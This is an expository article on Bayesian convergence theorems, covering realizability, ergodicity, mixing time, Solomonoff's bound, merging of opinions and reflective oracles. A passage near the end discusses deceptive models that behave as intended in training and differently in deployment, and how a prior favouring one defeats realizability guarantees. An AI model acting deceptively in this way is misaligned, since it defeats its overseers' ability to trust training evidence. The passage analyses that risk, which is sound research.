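# Realizability and Ergodicity in Bayesian Learning: What Convergence Guarantees Assume and How This Limits Learning Agents

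## What a Bayesian learner assumes, and the terms used to describe its environment

A Bayesian learner draws conclusions from data by assigning a probability to each of several hypotheses and updating those probabilities by Bayes' rule after each new observation. Much of the confidence in this method comes from convergence theorems, which show that, as data accumulate, the learner ends up predicting about as well as someone who knew the truth from the start. Most often, these theorems assume realizability, meaning that the true source of the data is among the learner's hypotheses. Proofs without this assumption usually assume ergodicity instead, which roughly means that one long record is representative of what comes later. A learner that also acts (an agent) needs further assumptions, because an action can do damage that no later action can repair.

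A hypothesis assigns a probability to each possible next observation, given everything observed so far. The prior is the learner's starting probability for each hypothesis, and the hypothesis class is the set of hypotheses to which the prior gives positive probability. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it assigned to the observed data. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and rescales the products to sum to one. The result is the posterior, which serves as the prior for the next observation.

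### One update in numbers

Suppose a learner considers two coins, one that lands heads with probability 3/4 and one that lands heads with probability 1/4. It gives each a prior of 1/2, so its probability for heads on the first flip is 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/2. The coin lands heads. Prior times likelihood is 3/8 for the heads-leaning coin and 1/8 for the tails-leaning one, and rescaling gives posteriors of 3/4 and 1/4. To predict the next flip, the learner averages the two coins' predictions, weighted by their posteriors, which gives 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8. Statisticians call this weighted average a mixture. After another head, the posteriors are 9/10 and 1/10, and the prediction rises to 7/10.

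Each head multiplies the odds by three and each tail divides them by three, so only the surplus of heads over tails matters. No finite number of tosses brings either coin's posterior probability to exactly zero. Crutchfield (2025) analyses the same two coins in *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts* and notes that chance fluctuations can at any point push the apparent bias back towards the other coin.

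The general rule has the same shape. Write $w_0(\nu)$ for the prior of hypothesis $\nu$ and $\nu(x_1,\dots,x_t)$ for the probability that $\nu$ gives to the first $t$ observations. Then the posterior is

$$w_t(\nu)=\frac{w_0(\nu)\,\nu(x_1,\dots,x_t)}{\sum_{\nu'}w_0(\nu')\,\nu'(x_1,\dots,x_t)}$$

and the learner's prediction for the next observation is the sum of the hypotheses' predictions, each multiplied by its $w_t$.

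### When the truth is in the class, and when it is not

If the coin lands heads three times in four, the learner above is in the realizable case. For a countable class (one whose members can be listed), realizability also requires the true hypothesis to have positive prior probability, however small. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth.

The essay *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a learner with a wider class of hypotheses. This learner assumes that the flips are independent, that the coin has a fixed bias, and that every bias is equally likely. Its predictions therefore follow Laplace's rule of succession, which gives heads a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$ after $h$ heads in $n$ flips. If the flips really are independent with a fixed bias, this probability converges to the true bias. The case counts as realizable even though each bias, as one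 point on a continuum, has prior probability zero.

Now suppose the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, but the learner still assumes independent flips. Laplace's rule converges to 1/2, and after a thousand alternations the learner still gives the next flip even odds, because no hypothesis in its class can express the pattern. This is the non-realizable case, and statisticians call such a prior misspecified. This situation is not unusual, because a learner with limited computing power cannot represent an exact hypothesis about a world more complex than itself.

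To say how wrong a hypothesis is, one needs a score. Under log loss, a forecaster who gave probability $p$ to what then happened pays $-\log_2 p$ bits: one bit for $p=1/2$, two bits for $p=1/4$, nothing for a certainty that proves right. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra log loss that a forecaster using the distribution $Q$ should expect to pay when the truth is $P$:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

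If a coin lands heads three times in four, a forecaster who assigns heads a probability of 1/2 has an average log loss about 0.19 bits per flip higher than one who knows the bias. The difference is about 0.79 bits if the forecaster assigns heads a probability of 1/4.

Over an unending sequence these extra losses pile up. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, points out that between any two different ergodic processes the total divergence is infinite, which makes it useless for ranking hypotheses. He works instead with the divergence per step, the KL divergence rate

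$$r(\nu)=\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{D(P_n\,\|\,\nu_n)}{n}$$

where $P_n$ is the true distribution of the first $n$ observations taken together and $\nu_n$ is the distribution that hypothesis $\nu$ gives them. The best approximation is the hypothesis in the class with the lowest rate. (An infinite class may have no single best member, only a series of better and better ones.)

Someone who knows the alternating coin's pattern loses nothing. A forecaster fixed at 1/2 loses one bit per flip, and a forecaster fixed at 3/4 loses 0.42 bits on each head and two on each tail, about 1.21 on average. So 1/2 is the best approximation, and Laplace's rule finds it. The essay calls this a reasonable approximation, which is true for estimating the long-run share of heads, but it is useless for betting on the next flip.

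The same essay gives a sequence on which even this fails. It starts with one head, two tails, four heads and eight tails, and each run is twice as long as the last. The share of heads never converges. Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of exactly 2/3 at the end of every run of heads, just before a longer run of tails, and a probability near 1/3 at the end of the later runs of tails. For every fixed bias except 1/2, the average log loss never stops oscillating, so the limit that defines the KL divergence rate does not exist.

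### One long run and many separate runs

In the doubling sequence, the past does not resemble the future. The usual way to require that resemblance starts with stationarity. A process is stationary if its statistics do not depend on the date, so a block of ten observations has the same probabilities whether it starts now or in a year.

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) explains ergodicity by comparing the time average, taken over one infinitely long run, with the ensemble average, taken at a fixed moment across a great many independent runs. In an ergodic process the two are equal, so, as Crutchfield puts it informally, one sufficiently long run is enough to estimate the statistics of the process.

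Independent flips of one coin are ergodic. Choosing between the heads-leaning and tails-leaning coins at random before the first flip, then using the chosen coin for every flip, gives a process that is stationary but not ergodic. Averaged over many repetitions of the whole procedure, any given flip lands heads half the time, but the long-run share of heads in a single run is either 3/4 or 1/4. A single run, however long, never includes a flip of the coin that wasn't chosen.

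Formally, a stationary process is ergodic if every shift-invariant event has probability 0 or 1 (*Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process*, 2021). An event is shift-invariant if deleting the first observation doesn't change whether it happens. For example, the event "the long-run share of heads is 3/4" is shift-invariant. It has probability 1/2 in the two-coin process, so that process is not ergodic.

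*Rademacher complexity of stationary sequences* (2011) cites a theorem that every stationary process, like the two-coin process, amounts to drawing an ergodic process at random and then running it forever. The paper concludes that non-ergodicity matters only to someone who considers several independent runs, since a single run comes from a single ergodic component. A learner who forecasts more of the same run can therefore ignore it. But it matters to a learner who trains on one run and then works in another, because that learner may have studied one coin and then be handed the other.

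Non-ergodic beliefs, however, are ordinary. A learner who follows Laplace's rule reasons as if a coin's bias were drawn at random once and the coin were then flipped forever. *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?* (2017) classifies this mixture of coin-flipping processes as non-ergodic. The process that generates the real flips can still be ergodic.

### Environments that respond to actions

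An agent's actions affect the data it receives, so ergodicity depends on both the environment and the agent's behaviour. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states and a set of actions. The current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of choosing each action. In general, these probabilities can depend on the whole history, but under a stationary policy they depend only on the current state. An MDP with a stationary policy becomes a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state.

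An agent in a building with two rooms chooses at each step to stay or to move. If staying fails one time in ten and puts the agent in the other room, every policy visits both rooms again and again. Sayedana, Caines and Mahajan (2024), in *Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes*, call an MDP of this kind recurrent, or ergodic.

If staying always works, an agent that always stays never sees the other room, though it could go there and come back at any time. Such an MDP is communicating, meaning that for any two states, some policy leads from one to the other. *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) gives only one difference between this and an ergodic MDP, which is that ergodicity requires every policy to lead from any state to any other.

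Finally, suppose the door locks behind anyone who enters the back room. An agent that stays in front never learns what is behind the door, and an agent that goes through never returns, so neither condition holds. If the back room gives less reward, it is a trap, meaning a state whose damage no later policy can undo. Environments of this general kind are called multichain, and *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) observes that a single trajectory in them need not provide data from all the relevant states.

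Two intermediate classes allow states that the agent leaves for good. In a unichain MDP, an agent following any given policy may leave some states for good, but it always ends up in the same closed set of states wherever it starts. A weakly communicating MDP is communicating apart from states that the agent leaves for good under every policy. Every recurrent MDP is both unichain and communicating, and every unichain or communicating MDP is weakly communicating.

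Authors often use "ergodicity" for any of these conditions, and some use it for others. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) reserves the word for MDPs in which every stationary policy gives a chain that connects all states and is also aperiodic, meaning that it does not return to its states on a fixed cycle. This excludes even the building where staying sometimes fails, because an agent that always moves there alternates between the rooms. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, applies the word to a theorem about MDPs with finite diameter (the average number of steps it takes to get from one state to any other), which is the much weaker communicating condition. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), "non-ergodic" describes environments with states from which the agent cannot escape. Ergodic theory, the branch of mathematics the term comes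 from, does not require aperiodicity, as *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) notes. A theorem "for ergodic MDPs" can therefore rest on a strong assumption or a fairly weak one, depending on how the paper defines the term.

### Mixing time

Ergodicity is a property of the infinite run and has no speed. Mixing time supplies one. Its definition needs a distance between probability distributions, and the usual choice is the total variation distance

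$$d_{TV}(\mu,\nu)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_x|\mu(x)-\nu(x)|$$

which is also the largest gap between the probabilities that $\mu$ and $\nu$ give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.

A stationary distribution $\pi$ of a Markov chain is a distribution over states that a further step leaves unchanged. If the chain is aperiodic and every starting point leads into one and the same recurrent class, then, as Baumann and colleagues recount, its distribution approaches $\pi$ from any start, with an error that shrinks geometrically. The mixing time is the number of steps until even the worst starting state $s$ is nearly forgotten:

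$$t_{mix}=\min\left\{t:\ \max_s d_{TV}\big(P^t(s,\cdot),\pi\big)\le \tfrac14\right\}$$

Here $P^t(s,\cdot)$ is the distribution over states $t$ steps after a start in $s$, and the threshold of 1/4 is a convention.

In the two-room example, the agent changes rooms with probability $q$ at each step. If $q>0$, it spends half its time in each room in the long run. After $t$ steps, the distance between the distribution of its location and this even split is $\frac12|1-2q|^t$. The mixing time is 4 steps for $q=1/10$ and 347 for $q=1/1000$. A learner needs far more data in the second case because consecutive observations are mostly the same. At $q=0$, the example reduces to the two-coin process, because the agent never leaves the room where it started and its distribution never approaches the even split.

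At the other extreme, $q=1$, the agent alternates. The distance stays at 1/2 forever and the mixing time is again infinite, but the time averages are exactly right. An alternating process whose first outcome is random is ergodic in the mathematical sense but never mixes. However, a stationary process whose distant future becomes independent of its past, in the sense called $\alpha$-mixing, is always ergodic.

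### Episodes, discounting and regret

An episode is a stretch of interaction that ends with a reset, which returns the environment to a starting state. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* gives repeated games of Go as an example, and argues that interaction without end is a more realistic assumption for an agent in the open world. A reset lets the agent recover from mistakes, since a player who ruins one game starts the next with an empty board. In a communicating environment, the agent can recover through its own actions.

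Without episodes, the sum of rewards can grow without limit, and then totals can't be compared. One solution is discounting, which multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, for some $\gamma$ below 1. The sum is often also multiplied by $1-\gamma$ so that it stays between 0 and 1 whenever each reward does. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The other solution is to use the average reward per step.

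Regret is the total reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the true environment. Sayedana and colleagues distinguish two versions. The first is the best achievable average reward $J^*$ times the number of steps $T$, minus the reward the agent collected. The second is the reward the optimal policy would have collected with the same random outcomes, minus the agent's reward. They prove that the two differ by at most about $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, so a guarantee at that rate for one also holds for the other. Their proof assumes that $J^*$ is the same from every starting state. This is true if the environment is weakly communicating, but can fail if, for example, a locked door cuts off part of the environment.

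The growth rate of regret matters most. The average loss per step approaches zero if regret grows more slowly than $T$, but stays constant if regret grows in proportion to $T$. Bayesian regret averages regret over environments drawn from the prior, so a policy with low Bayesian regret can still do very badly in an environment to which the prior gave little weight.

### Beliefs, predictions and actions

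"Convergence" can mean that the learner's beliefs settle, that its predictions become accurate, or that its actions become good. One of these can easily happen without the others. For example, the learner that assumes independent flips becomes ever more certain that the alternating coin has a bias of 1/2, so its beliefs settle, but its predictions do not improve.

An agent can also predict accurately and act poorly, even when its prior contains the truth. Suppose an agent knows that lever A pays out half the time. It believes lever B pays out either 90% or 20% of the time, and assigns the higher rate a probability of 0.3, so it expects B to pay out 41% of the time. If the agent cares only about the next reward, it always pulls A. Its forecasts for A are perfect, but its belief about B stays at 0.3 because pulling A gives it no information about B. If B actually pays out 90% of the time, the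 agent loses an average of 0.4 payouts per step forever.

The literature marks this gap with the term "on-policy", which refers to what happens under the policy the agent follows. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) treats it as well known that a Bayesian's on-policy predictions approach the truth with probability 1. *Exploration Potential* (2016) states that if the class contains the true environment, the agent learns to predict the reward of its own policy. However, it may never learn the value of any other policy, including the best one, and its model need not converge to the truth. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) states that even when a Bayesian agent's actions become good, its posterior generally ends up on a group of environments that the agent cannot tell apart from the true one.

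Good action can also be defined in several ways. An agent is asymptotically optimal if the value of its policy approaches the value of the optimal policy. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* distinguishes a strong form of this property from a weak form, which requires convergence only on average over time. Both forms compare the agent's policy with the best policy available from its current situation. An agent that enters an inescapable "hell" state therefore counts as optimal, because every action there is equally bad. Its regret, however, keeps growing at a constant rate while it remains there, because regret compares the agent with the best policy from the first step on.

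## Proofs for a learner whose prior contains the true environment

When the hypothesis class contains the truth, most provable results about a Bayesian learner's predictions follow from one short inequality, which compares the learner's mixture with each hypothesis in it.

### The most a mixture can lose

Write $\xi$ for the mixture. The probability it gives to the first $n$ observations is a weighted sum over hypotheses. No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one term:

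$$\xi(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{\nu'}w_0(\nu')\,\nu'(x_1,\dots,x_n)\ \ge\ w_0(\nu)\,\nu(x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

Now take $-\log_2$ of both ends:

$$-\log_2\xi(x_1,\dots,x_n)\ \le\ -\log_2\nu(x_1,\dots,x_n)+\log_2\frac{1}{w_0(\nu)}$$

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the left side is the learner's total log loss, and the first term on the right is the total log loss of a forecaster who used $\nu$ throughout. The learner's total loss never exceeds that forecaster's by more than $\log_2(1/w_0(\nu))$ bits, however long the run. This limit is about 10 bits for a hypothesis with a prior of 1/1000 and about 20 bits for one with a prior of one in a million.

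The two coins from the previous section show how the learner approaches the limit. The learner gave two heads in a row a probability of 1/2 × 5/8 = 5/16, and the heads-leaning coin gave them 9/16. So the learner is $\log_2(9/5)$, or about 0.85 bits, behind, and the limit for a prior of 1/2 is one bit. The heads-leaning coin's posterior is now 9/10, which is also 9/5 times its prior. Bayes' rule makes the deficit equal to $\log_2(w_n/w_0)$ at every step, where $w_n$ is the posterior after $n$ observations and $w_0$ is the prior. The deficit can't pass the limit because a posterior can't exceed 1. *Embedded World-Models*, an essay by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the hypotheses as experts and the posterior as the learner's trust in each. Once an expert has beaten the learner by the full limit, the learner trusts it completely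 and copies its predictions.

The derivation does not use the true environment, so the inequality holds on every sequence and for every hypothesis in the class, true or false. Realizability adds the assumption that one of these hypotheses is true. No forecaster has a lower expected log loss than the true hypothesis, so the learner's total expected extra log loss from not knowing the truth at the start is at most 10 bits.

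For a learner who follows Laplace's rule, the limit is infinite, because each exact bias has prior probability zero. A direct calculation still gives a useful limit. The rule assigns any particular sequence of $n$ flips with $h$ heads a probability of $1/\big((n+1)\binom{n}{h}\big)$, so the learner is never more than $\log_2(n+1)$ bits behind any fixed bias. After 1,000 flips with 750 heads, it is about 4.9 bits behind a forecaster fixed at 3/4. The deficit keeps growing, but so slowly that the deficit per flip goes to zero.

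### Solomonoff's bound

Ray Solomonoff applied this reasoning to a class that includes every probability distribution a computer program can compute. Each hypothesis $\mu$ gets a weight of $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. If that program is 100 bits long, the learner's total log loss therefore exceeds the hypothesis's own by at most 100 bits.

Solomonoff's bound turns this into a statement about errors. Suppose $\mu$ is the truth and each observation is a 0 or a 1. At each step, the learner's expected extra log loss is the KL divergence from $\mu$'s prediction to the learner's, which is never negative. The expected total is at most $K(\mu)$ bits. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, says that the KL divergence in bits is at least $2/\ln 2$ times the squared difference between the two predicted probabilities. Together these give

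$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\xi(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\ \le\ \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the observations before step $t$. The same argument works for any countable class if $\log_2(1/w_0(\mu))$ replaces $K(\mu)$. With a prior of 1/1000, the right side is about 3.45, so the learner should expect to be off by more than 0.1 on at most 345 steps in an infinite run.

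The bound does not limit when those steps occur. Two hypotheses might make the same predictions for a million steps and then differ, and no observation before that point helps the learner choose between them.

Solomonoff's theorem assumes that the data come from a computable probability distribution, but the learner itself is not computable. Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that this is because no program can list all the computable distributions and nothing else. Solomonoff's class therefore also includes "semimeasures", defective distributions that can lose probability as a sequence gets longer. The resulting predictions are only limit-computable, which means a program can produce guesses that converge to the right number, but nobody can tell how close the current guess is.

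### Doob's theorem and the merging of opinions

Joseph Doob's 1949 theorem is about the learner's beliefs, whereas Solomonoff's bound is about its predictions. The theorem assumes that nature draws a hypothesis at random from the learner's own prior and generates the data from it, and that an infinite record would be enough to identify the hypothesis. Under these assumptions, the learner's posterior concentrates on that hypothesis with probability 1. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, gives an example in which the second assumption fails. A learner watches coin tosses and tries to work out which way the coin is biased and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses reveal the bias but never the denomination.

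The hypotheses on which the learner would fail form a set with prior probability zero. In a countable class where every hypothesis has positive prior probability, that set is empty, so the theorem covers every member of the class. In a continuous class, each hypothesis usually has prior probability zero, and then the theorem guarantees nothing about any particular one.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a stronger statement about predictions in 1962. Vovk (2007), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, describes it as apparently the first general result on the convergence of successful forecasters' predictions. Let $P$ be the true distribution over infinite sequences and $Q$ the learner's. The theorem assumes that $P$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $Q$, meaning that any event with probability 0 under $Q$ also has probability 0 under $P$. Then, with $P$-probability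 1,

$$\sup_A\big|P(A\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)-Q(A\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\big|\to 0$$

where $A$ ranges over all events, including events about the whole infinite future. A grain of truth is enough for the assumption, because if $Q$ is at least $w_0P$ everywhere, then $Q(A)=0$ forces $P(A)=0$. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary as well.

Laplace's rule shows how much stronger this is than accurate prediction of the next step. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 3/4. The long-run share of heads is then exactly 3/4 with probability 1, but the learner gives that event probability 0 at the start and after any amount of data, because a continuous posterior gives no weight to a single point. The gap in the theorem therefore stays at 1 forever, even though the learner's forecasts for the next flip, or the next hundred, converge to the truth.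 This weaker convergence is enough for an agent that discounts future rewards, because nearly all of its discounted reward arrives within some fixed number of steps.

What the theorem's "probability 1" guarantees depends on whether $P$ is the true distribution of the data or one forecaster's opinion. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that, on a Bayesian reading, the theorem concerns only one forecaster's belief that the two sets of forecasts will converge. This is a much weaker result than showing that they actually will, which requires $P$ to be the true distribution.

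### Why these proofs do not need ergodicity

None of these arguments averages over time or requires the past to resemble the future. Laplace's rule goes wrong repeatedly on the earlier sequence of one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. Suppose the learner also has the hypothesis that each run is twice as long as the last, with a prior of 1/1000. That hypothesis predicts every flip with certainty, so it has zero log loss, and the learner's total log loss on the whole infinite sequence is at most 10 bits. The learner no longer relies on the share of heads, which still never settles.

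Ergodicity lets a learner extrapolate from the statistics of its past observations. A learner whose prior contains the true environment doesn't need those statistics to be stable, because the true hypothesis already describes how the future will differ from the past. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) presents this as an advantage of Bayesian agents in settings with several learners. Each learner's environment changes as the others learn, which violates the stationarity that standard reinforcement learning assumes. Bayesian predictions still converge if the prior has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the true environment positive probability. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) likewise assumes that the environment is computable but not that it is stationary, ergodic or finite.

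### What the theorems leave open

For an agent that acts, these guarantees cover only the observations its own policy produces. Every theorem above holds for the previous section's agent that always pulls lever A, yet the agent never learns that B is better. Leike and colleagues' version of the guarantee for rewards has the same limit, which is especially serious when a wrong action can't be undone.

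Doob's exceptional set is a separate difficulty, and it affects learners that only predict. David Freedman studied it in the 1960s for repeated independent trials, and Belot surveys his results. If each trial has finitely many possible outcomes, as with a die, the posterior converges to the true chances whenever the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of them. Laplace's rule meets this condition for every bias.

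If there are infinitely many possible outcomes, as when each observation is a count with no upper limit, the condition is not enough. Freedman showed that for any two hypotheses, there is a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the first, yet leads the learner to become certain of the second when the first is true. He also showed that with most priors that spread probability over the whole space, the learner converges to the truth only if the truth belongs to a negligible set of hypotheses. "Most" and "negligible" are meant topologically. A negligible (or "meagre") set is a countable union of sets, each so sparse that every open region contains a smaller open region that doesn't overlap it.

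Freedman's result doesn't show that failure is common in practice, because some priors always converge on this problem and statisticians don't choose their priors at random. But in 1986 he and Persi Diaconis found failures with fairly natural priors, in the everyday problem of estimating a quantity from noisy measurements when the distribution of the noise is unknown.

Belot adds an example without noise. A learner sees the binary digits of a number one at a time and has to judge whether the number is rational. Suppose it gives half its prior to a fair coin and spreads the other half over all the rational sequences. No finite string of digits permanently settles its judgment, so an adversary can show digits from a rational sequence until the learner thinks "rational" more likely than not, switch to an irrational one until the learner changes its mind, and so on forever. Belot calls such learners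 "flummoxed", and proves that for any learner open-minded in this way, the sequences that flummox it are topologically typical. Yet the learner gives the set of these sequences a prior probability of zero. Belot concludes that Bayesianism makes a kind of arrogance compulsory, since it requires learners to be certain of success at tasks where failure is typical.

This does not contradict the theorems for countable classes. Every rational sequence has positive weight in that prior, and a learner who sees one becomes certain of the right answer. The sequences on which the learner fails are all irrational, and each has prior probability zero. Even on those, the learner loses at most one bit more than a forecaster who treats every digit as a fair coin flip.

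Even when the true environment has positive prior probability, the strength of the guarantee depends on how large that probability is. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher who works on learning theory, distinguishes two uses of "realizability". In worst-case analysis, it means only that the truth is in the class. In a Bayesian setting, it means that the bounds scale with the truth's prior probability, so one can reason as if nature had drawn the environment from the prior. Suppose that a learner's loss, averaged over the prior, is at most $\varepsilon$, and that losses are never negative. The true environment contributes its weight $w$ times its own loss to this average, so the loss in the true environment is at most $\varepsilon/w$. An average loss of 0.001 and a weight of 1/1000 give a bound of 1, which guarantees nothing if 1 is the worst possible loss. The bound for log loss is much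 less sensitive to the prior weight, since halving the weight adds only one bit to it but doubles $\varepsilon/w$.

Kosoy applied the idea to training, arguing that if designers sample training environments from the prior, and deployment is one more sample from it, then nothing distinguishes deployment from training. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, worried about deceptive models, which behave as intended in training and differently later. If the prior favours a deceptive model over the intended one, and the two behave identically in training, then giving the intended model positive prior probability doesn't help. He agreed that on Kosoy's definition the difficulty lies in the realizability assumption, but seriously doubted that the assumption could be applied in practice.

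The bounded-loss inequality partly supports his worry. Suppose the prior favours the wrong hypothesis by a thousand to one, and both hypotheses make the same predictions throughout training. The posterior odds then stay at a thousand to one. At the first step where the two disagree, the learner gives the correct prediction a probability of about 1/1000 and loses almost 10 bits. That loss is within the bound, and it may do little harm if the learner only forecasts. But if the learner is an agent, one confident mistake could do great harm, which log loss doesn't measure.

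### Whether an agent can hold a true hypothesis

These proofs all assume that the true environment is in the hypothesis class. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* argues that this can't hold for an agent in the real world. To update on an observation, a Bayesian has to compute the probability that each hypothesis gave it. An agent therefore can't use a hypothesis that takes more computation than the agent has, a limitation the essay calls irreflexivity. But the agent runs on hardware that is part of the world, so an exact hypothesis about the world would have to include the agent along with everything else, and would take more computation than the agent has.

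The same goes for agents that model each other. If a predictor called Omega has a perfect model of Bob, then Bob can't have a perfect model of Omega, because that model would contain a perfect model of Bob. Kosoy, quoted in the essay, says Bayesian agents hold "a dogmatic belief" that the world is computationally simple, since they give probability 1 to a class in which every hypothesis takes little compute.

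A short description can still have consequences that take a great deal of computation to work out. MIRI raises the possibility that an agent smaller than the world might know the exact laws of physics and the initial conditions, yet be able to work out only very roughly what follows from them. Such an agent has the true hypothesis in one sense, but it doesn't know what the hypothesis predicts, so it can't use Bayes' rule to update the hypothesis's probability after each observation. The theorems above assume logical omniscience, which means that the learner knows every consequence of its beliefs.

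A commenter on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* offered a counterexample to the idea that a learner has to be able to compute its hypotheses. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines. Suppose an unknown function gives each graph a number, and the learner knows that the number is either the size of the largest clique (a group of points that are all joined to each other) or the size of the largest independent set (a group in which no two points are joined). As far as anyone knows, both are infeasible to compute for large graphs. But a learner who can choose which graphs to ask about needs only one question, about a graph of $n$ points in which every pair is joined. The answer is $n$ if the function measures cliques and 1 if it measures independent sets. The commenter concluded that the difficulty of learning must depend on the complexity of the whole class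 of hypotheses, not on how hard each one is to compute.

Kosoy accepts the example but calls it mostly immaterial. She argues that, outside contrived cases, a class that is feasible to learn rarely contains hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate. Escaping non-realizability would require a class that people can specify in practice, that is feasible to learn, and that contains an exact description of the real universe. She finds it extremely implausible that any class has all three properties, because designers use learning algorithms precisely when they don't know enough to narrow the class by hand.

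This is a judgement about plausibility, not a theorem, but there is another reason to doubt that the counterexample rescues the guarantees in this section. After its one question, the learner knows which function it faces but still can't compute the number for the next large graph. Merging and bounded log loss are properties of a learner's predictions, so a learner gets them only if it can compute the probabilities.

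### Players who try to predict each other

In game theory, the assumption can be impossible to satisfy even with unlimited computing power. MIRI gives the example of someone mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and then build the road to prove it wrong, so no map can be right. Two players of rock-paper-scissors are in a similar position if each tries to predict the other and win.

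The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, for example, each player picks each move with probability 1/3. In an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, nobody can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing only their own strategy. Both definitions describe play that is stable once the players have reached it, but they don't explain how players who are still learning about each other would get there.

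Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a convergence result in 1993 for games that repeat forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees everyone's past moves, holds a prior over the others' strategies, and always acts optimally given its beliefs. If every player's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the others' actual strategies, then with probability 1, after some time, play closely resembles an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer first use the merging of opinions to show that the players learn to predict the actual course of play. Because the players act optimally on these predictions, their play is close to equilibrium. They don't need to know each other's payoffs or to experiment deliberately.

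Beliefs that meet this condition are hard to find. Each player's optimal strategy depends on its prior over the others' strategies, and the others' priors must give that optimal strategy some weight. A small class of strategies works in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where both players do better if both cooperate but each gains by defecting. These strategies cooperate until some step $t$, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. If a player believes the other uses one of these strategies, its own best strategy is also one of them. But if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best strategy may lie outside the class. Leike and colleagues regard this as typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers.

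For a long time it looked as if no large class could work. John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that, for a broad range of repeated games, no class of strategies meets four conditions at once:

- each player learns to predict the others;
- the class is closed under simple changes, such as renaming the actions;
- for every randomized strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only ever takes actions to which the randomized strategy gives more than some fixed probability;
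- each player always has a nearly optimal reply within the class.

In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. A rational player randomizes only if both sides have exactly the same expected payoff. Foster and Young add a small random amount to the payoffs, so exact ties have probability zero and rational players never randomize. A rational opponent that can predict such a player would exploit it, and an opponent that can't predict it has failed to learn.

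### Reflective oracles

Computability theory provided a way to avoid these results. If each player tries to predict the other by running the other's program, the two simulations call each other endlessly. In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed giving every program access to a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. A question consists of a program, an input and a number $p$. The oracle answers yes if the program outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, and no if the probability is less than $p$. If the probability equals $p$, it may answer at random. If the program sometimes runs forever, the oracle may assign the missing probability to either output.

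The oracle avoids contradictions because it can randomize its answers. For example, a program might ask the oracle whether the program is more likely to output 1 than 0, and then do the opposite of the answer. Any fixed answer would be false. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case.

Leike and colleagues consider the class of all environments that a randomized program can compute with one such oracle. This class contains the Bayesian mixture over its own members. The optimal policy for any environment in the class is also computable with the oracle, because an agent choosing between two actions can write a program that outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 exactly when the first action is better, and then query the oracle about it. A Bayesian agent can therefore have a grain of truth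 even if its environment contains other Bayesian agents as powerful as itself.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) explain in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* how this class avoids the impossibility results. It fails Nachbar's third condition because it contains a randomized strategy that at step $t$ consults the oracle about the $t$-th program on the list and does the opposite, so every deterministic strategy in the class at some point takes an action that this one would never take. Foster and Young's result doesn't apply because the class is countable and can't accommodate payoffs shifted by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle also has enough influence over programs that never halt to make the two sides of the penny exactly equal in value, so rational players can randomize.

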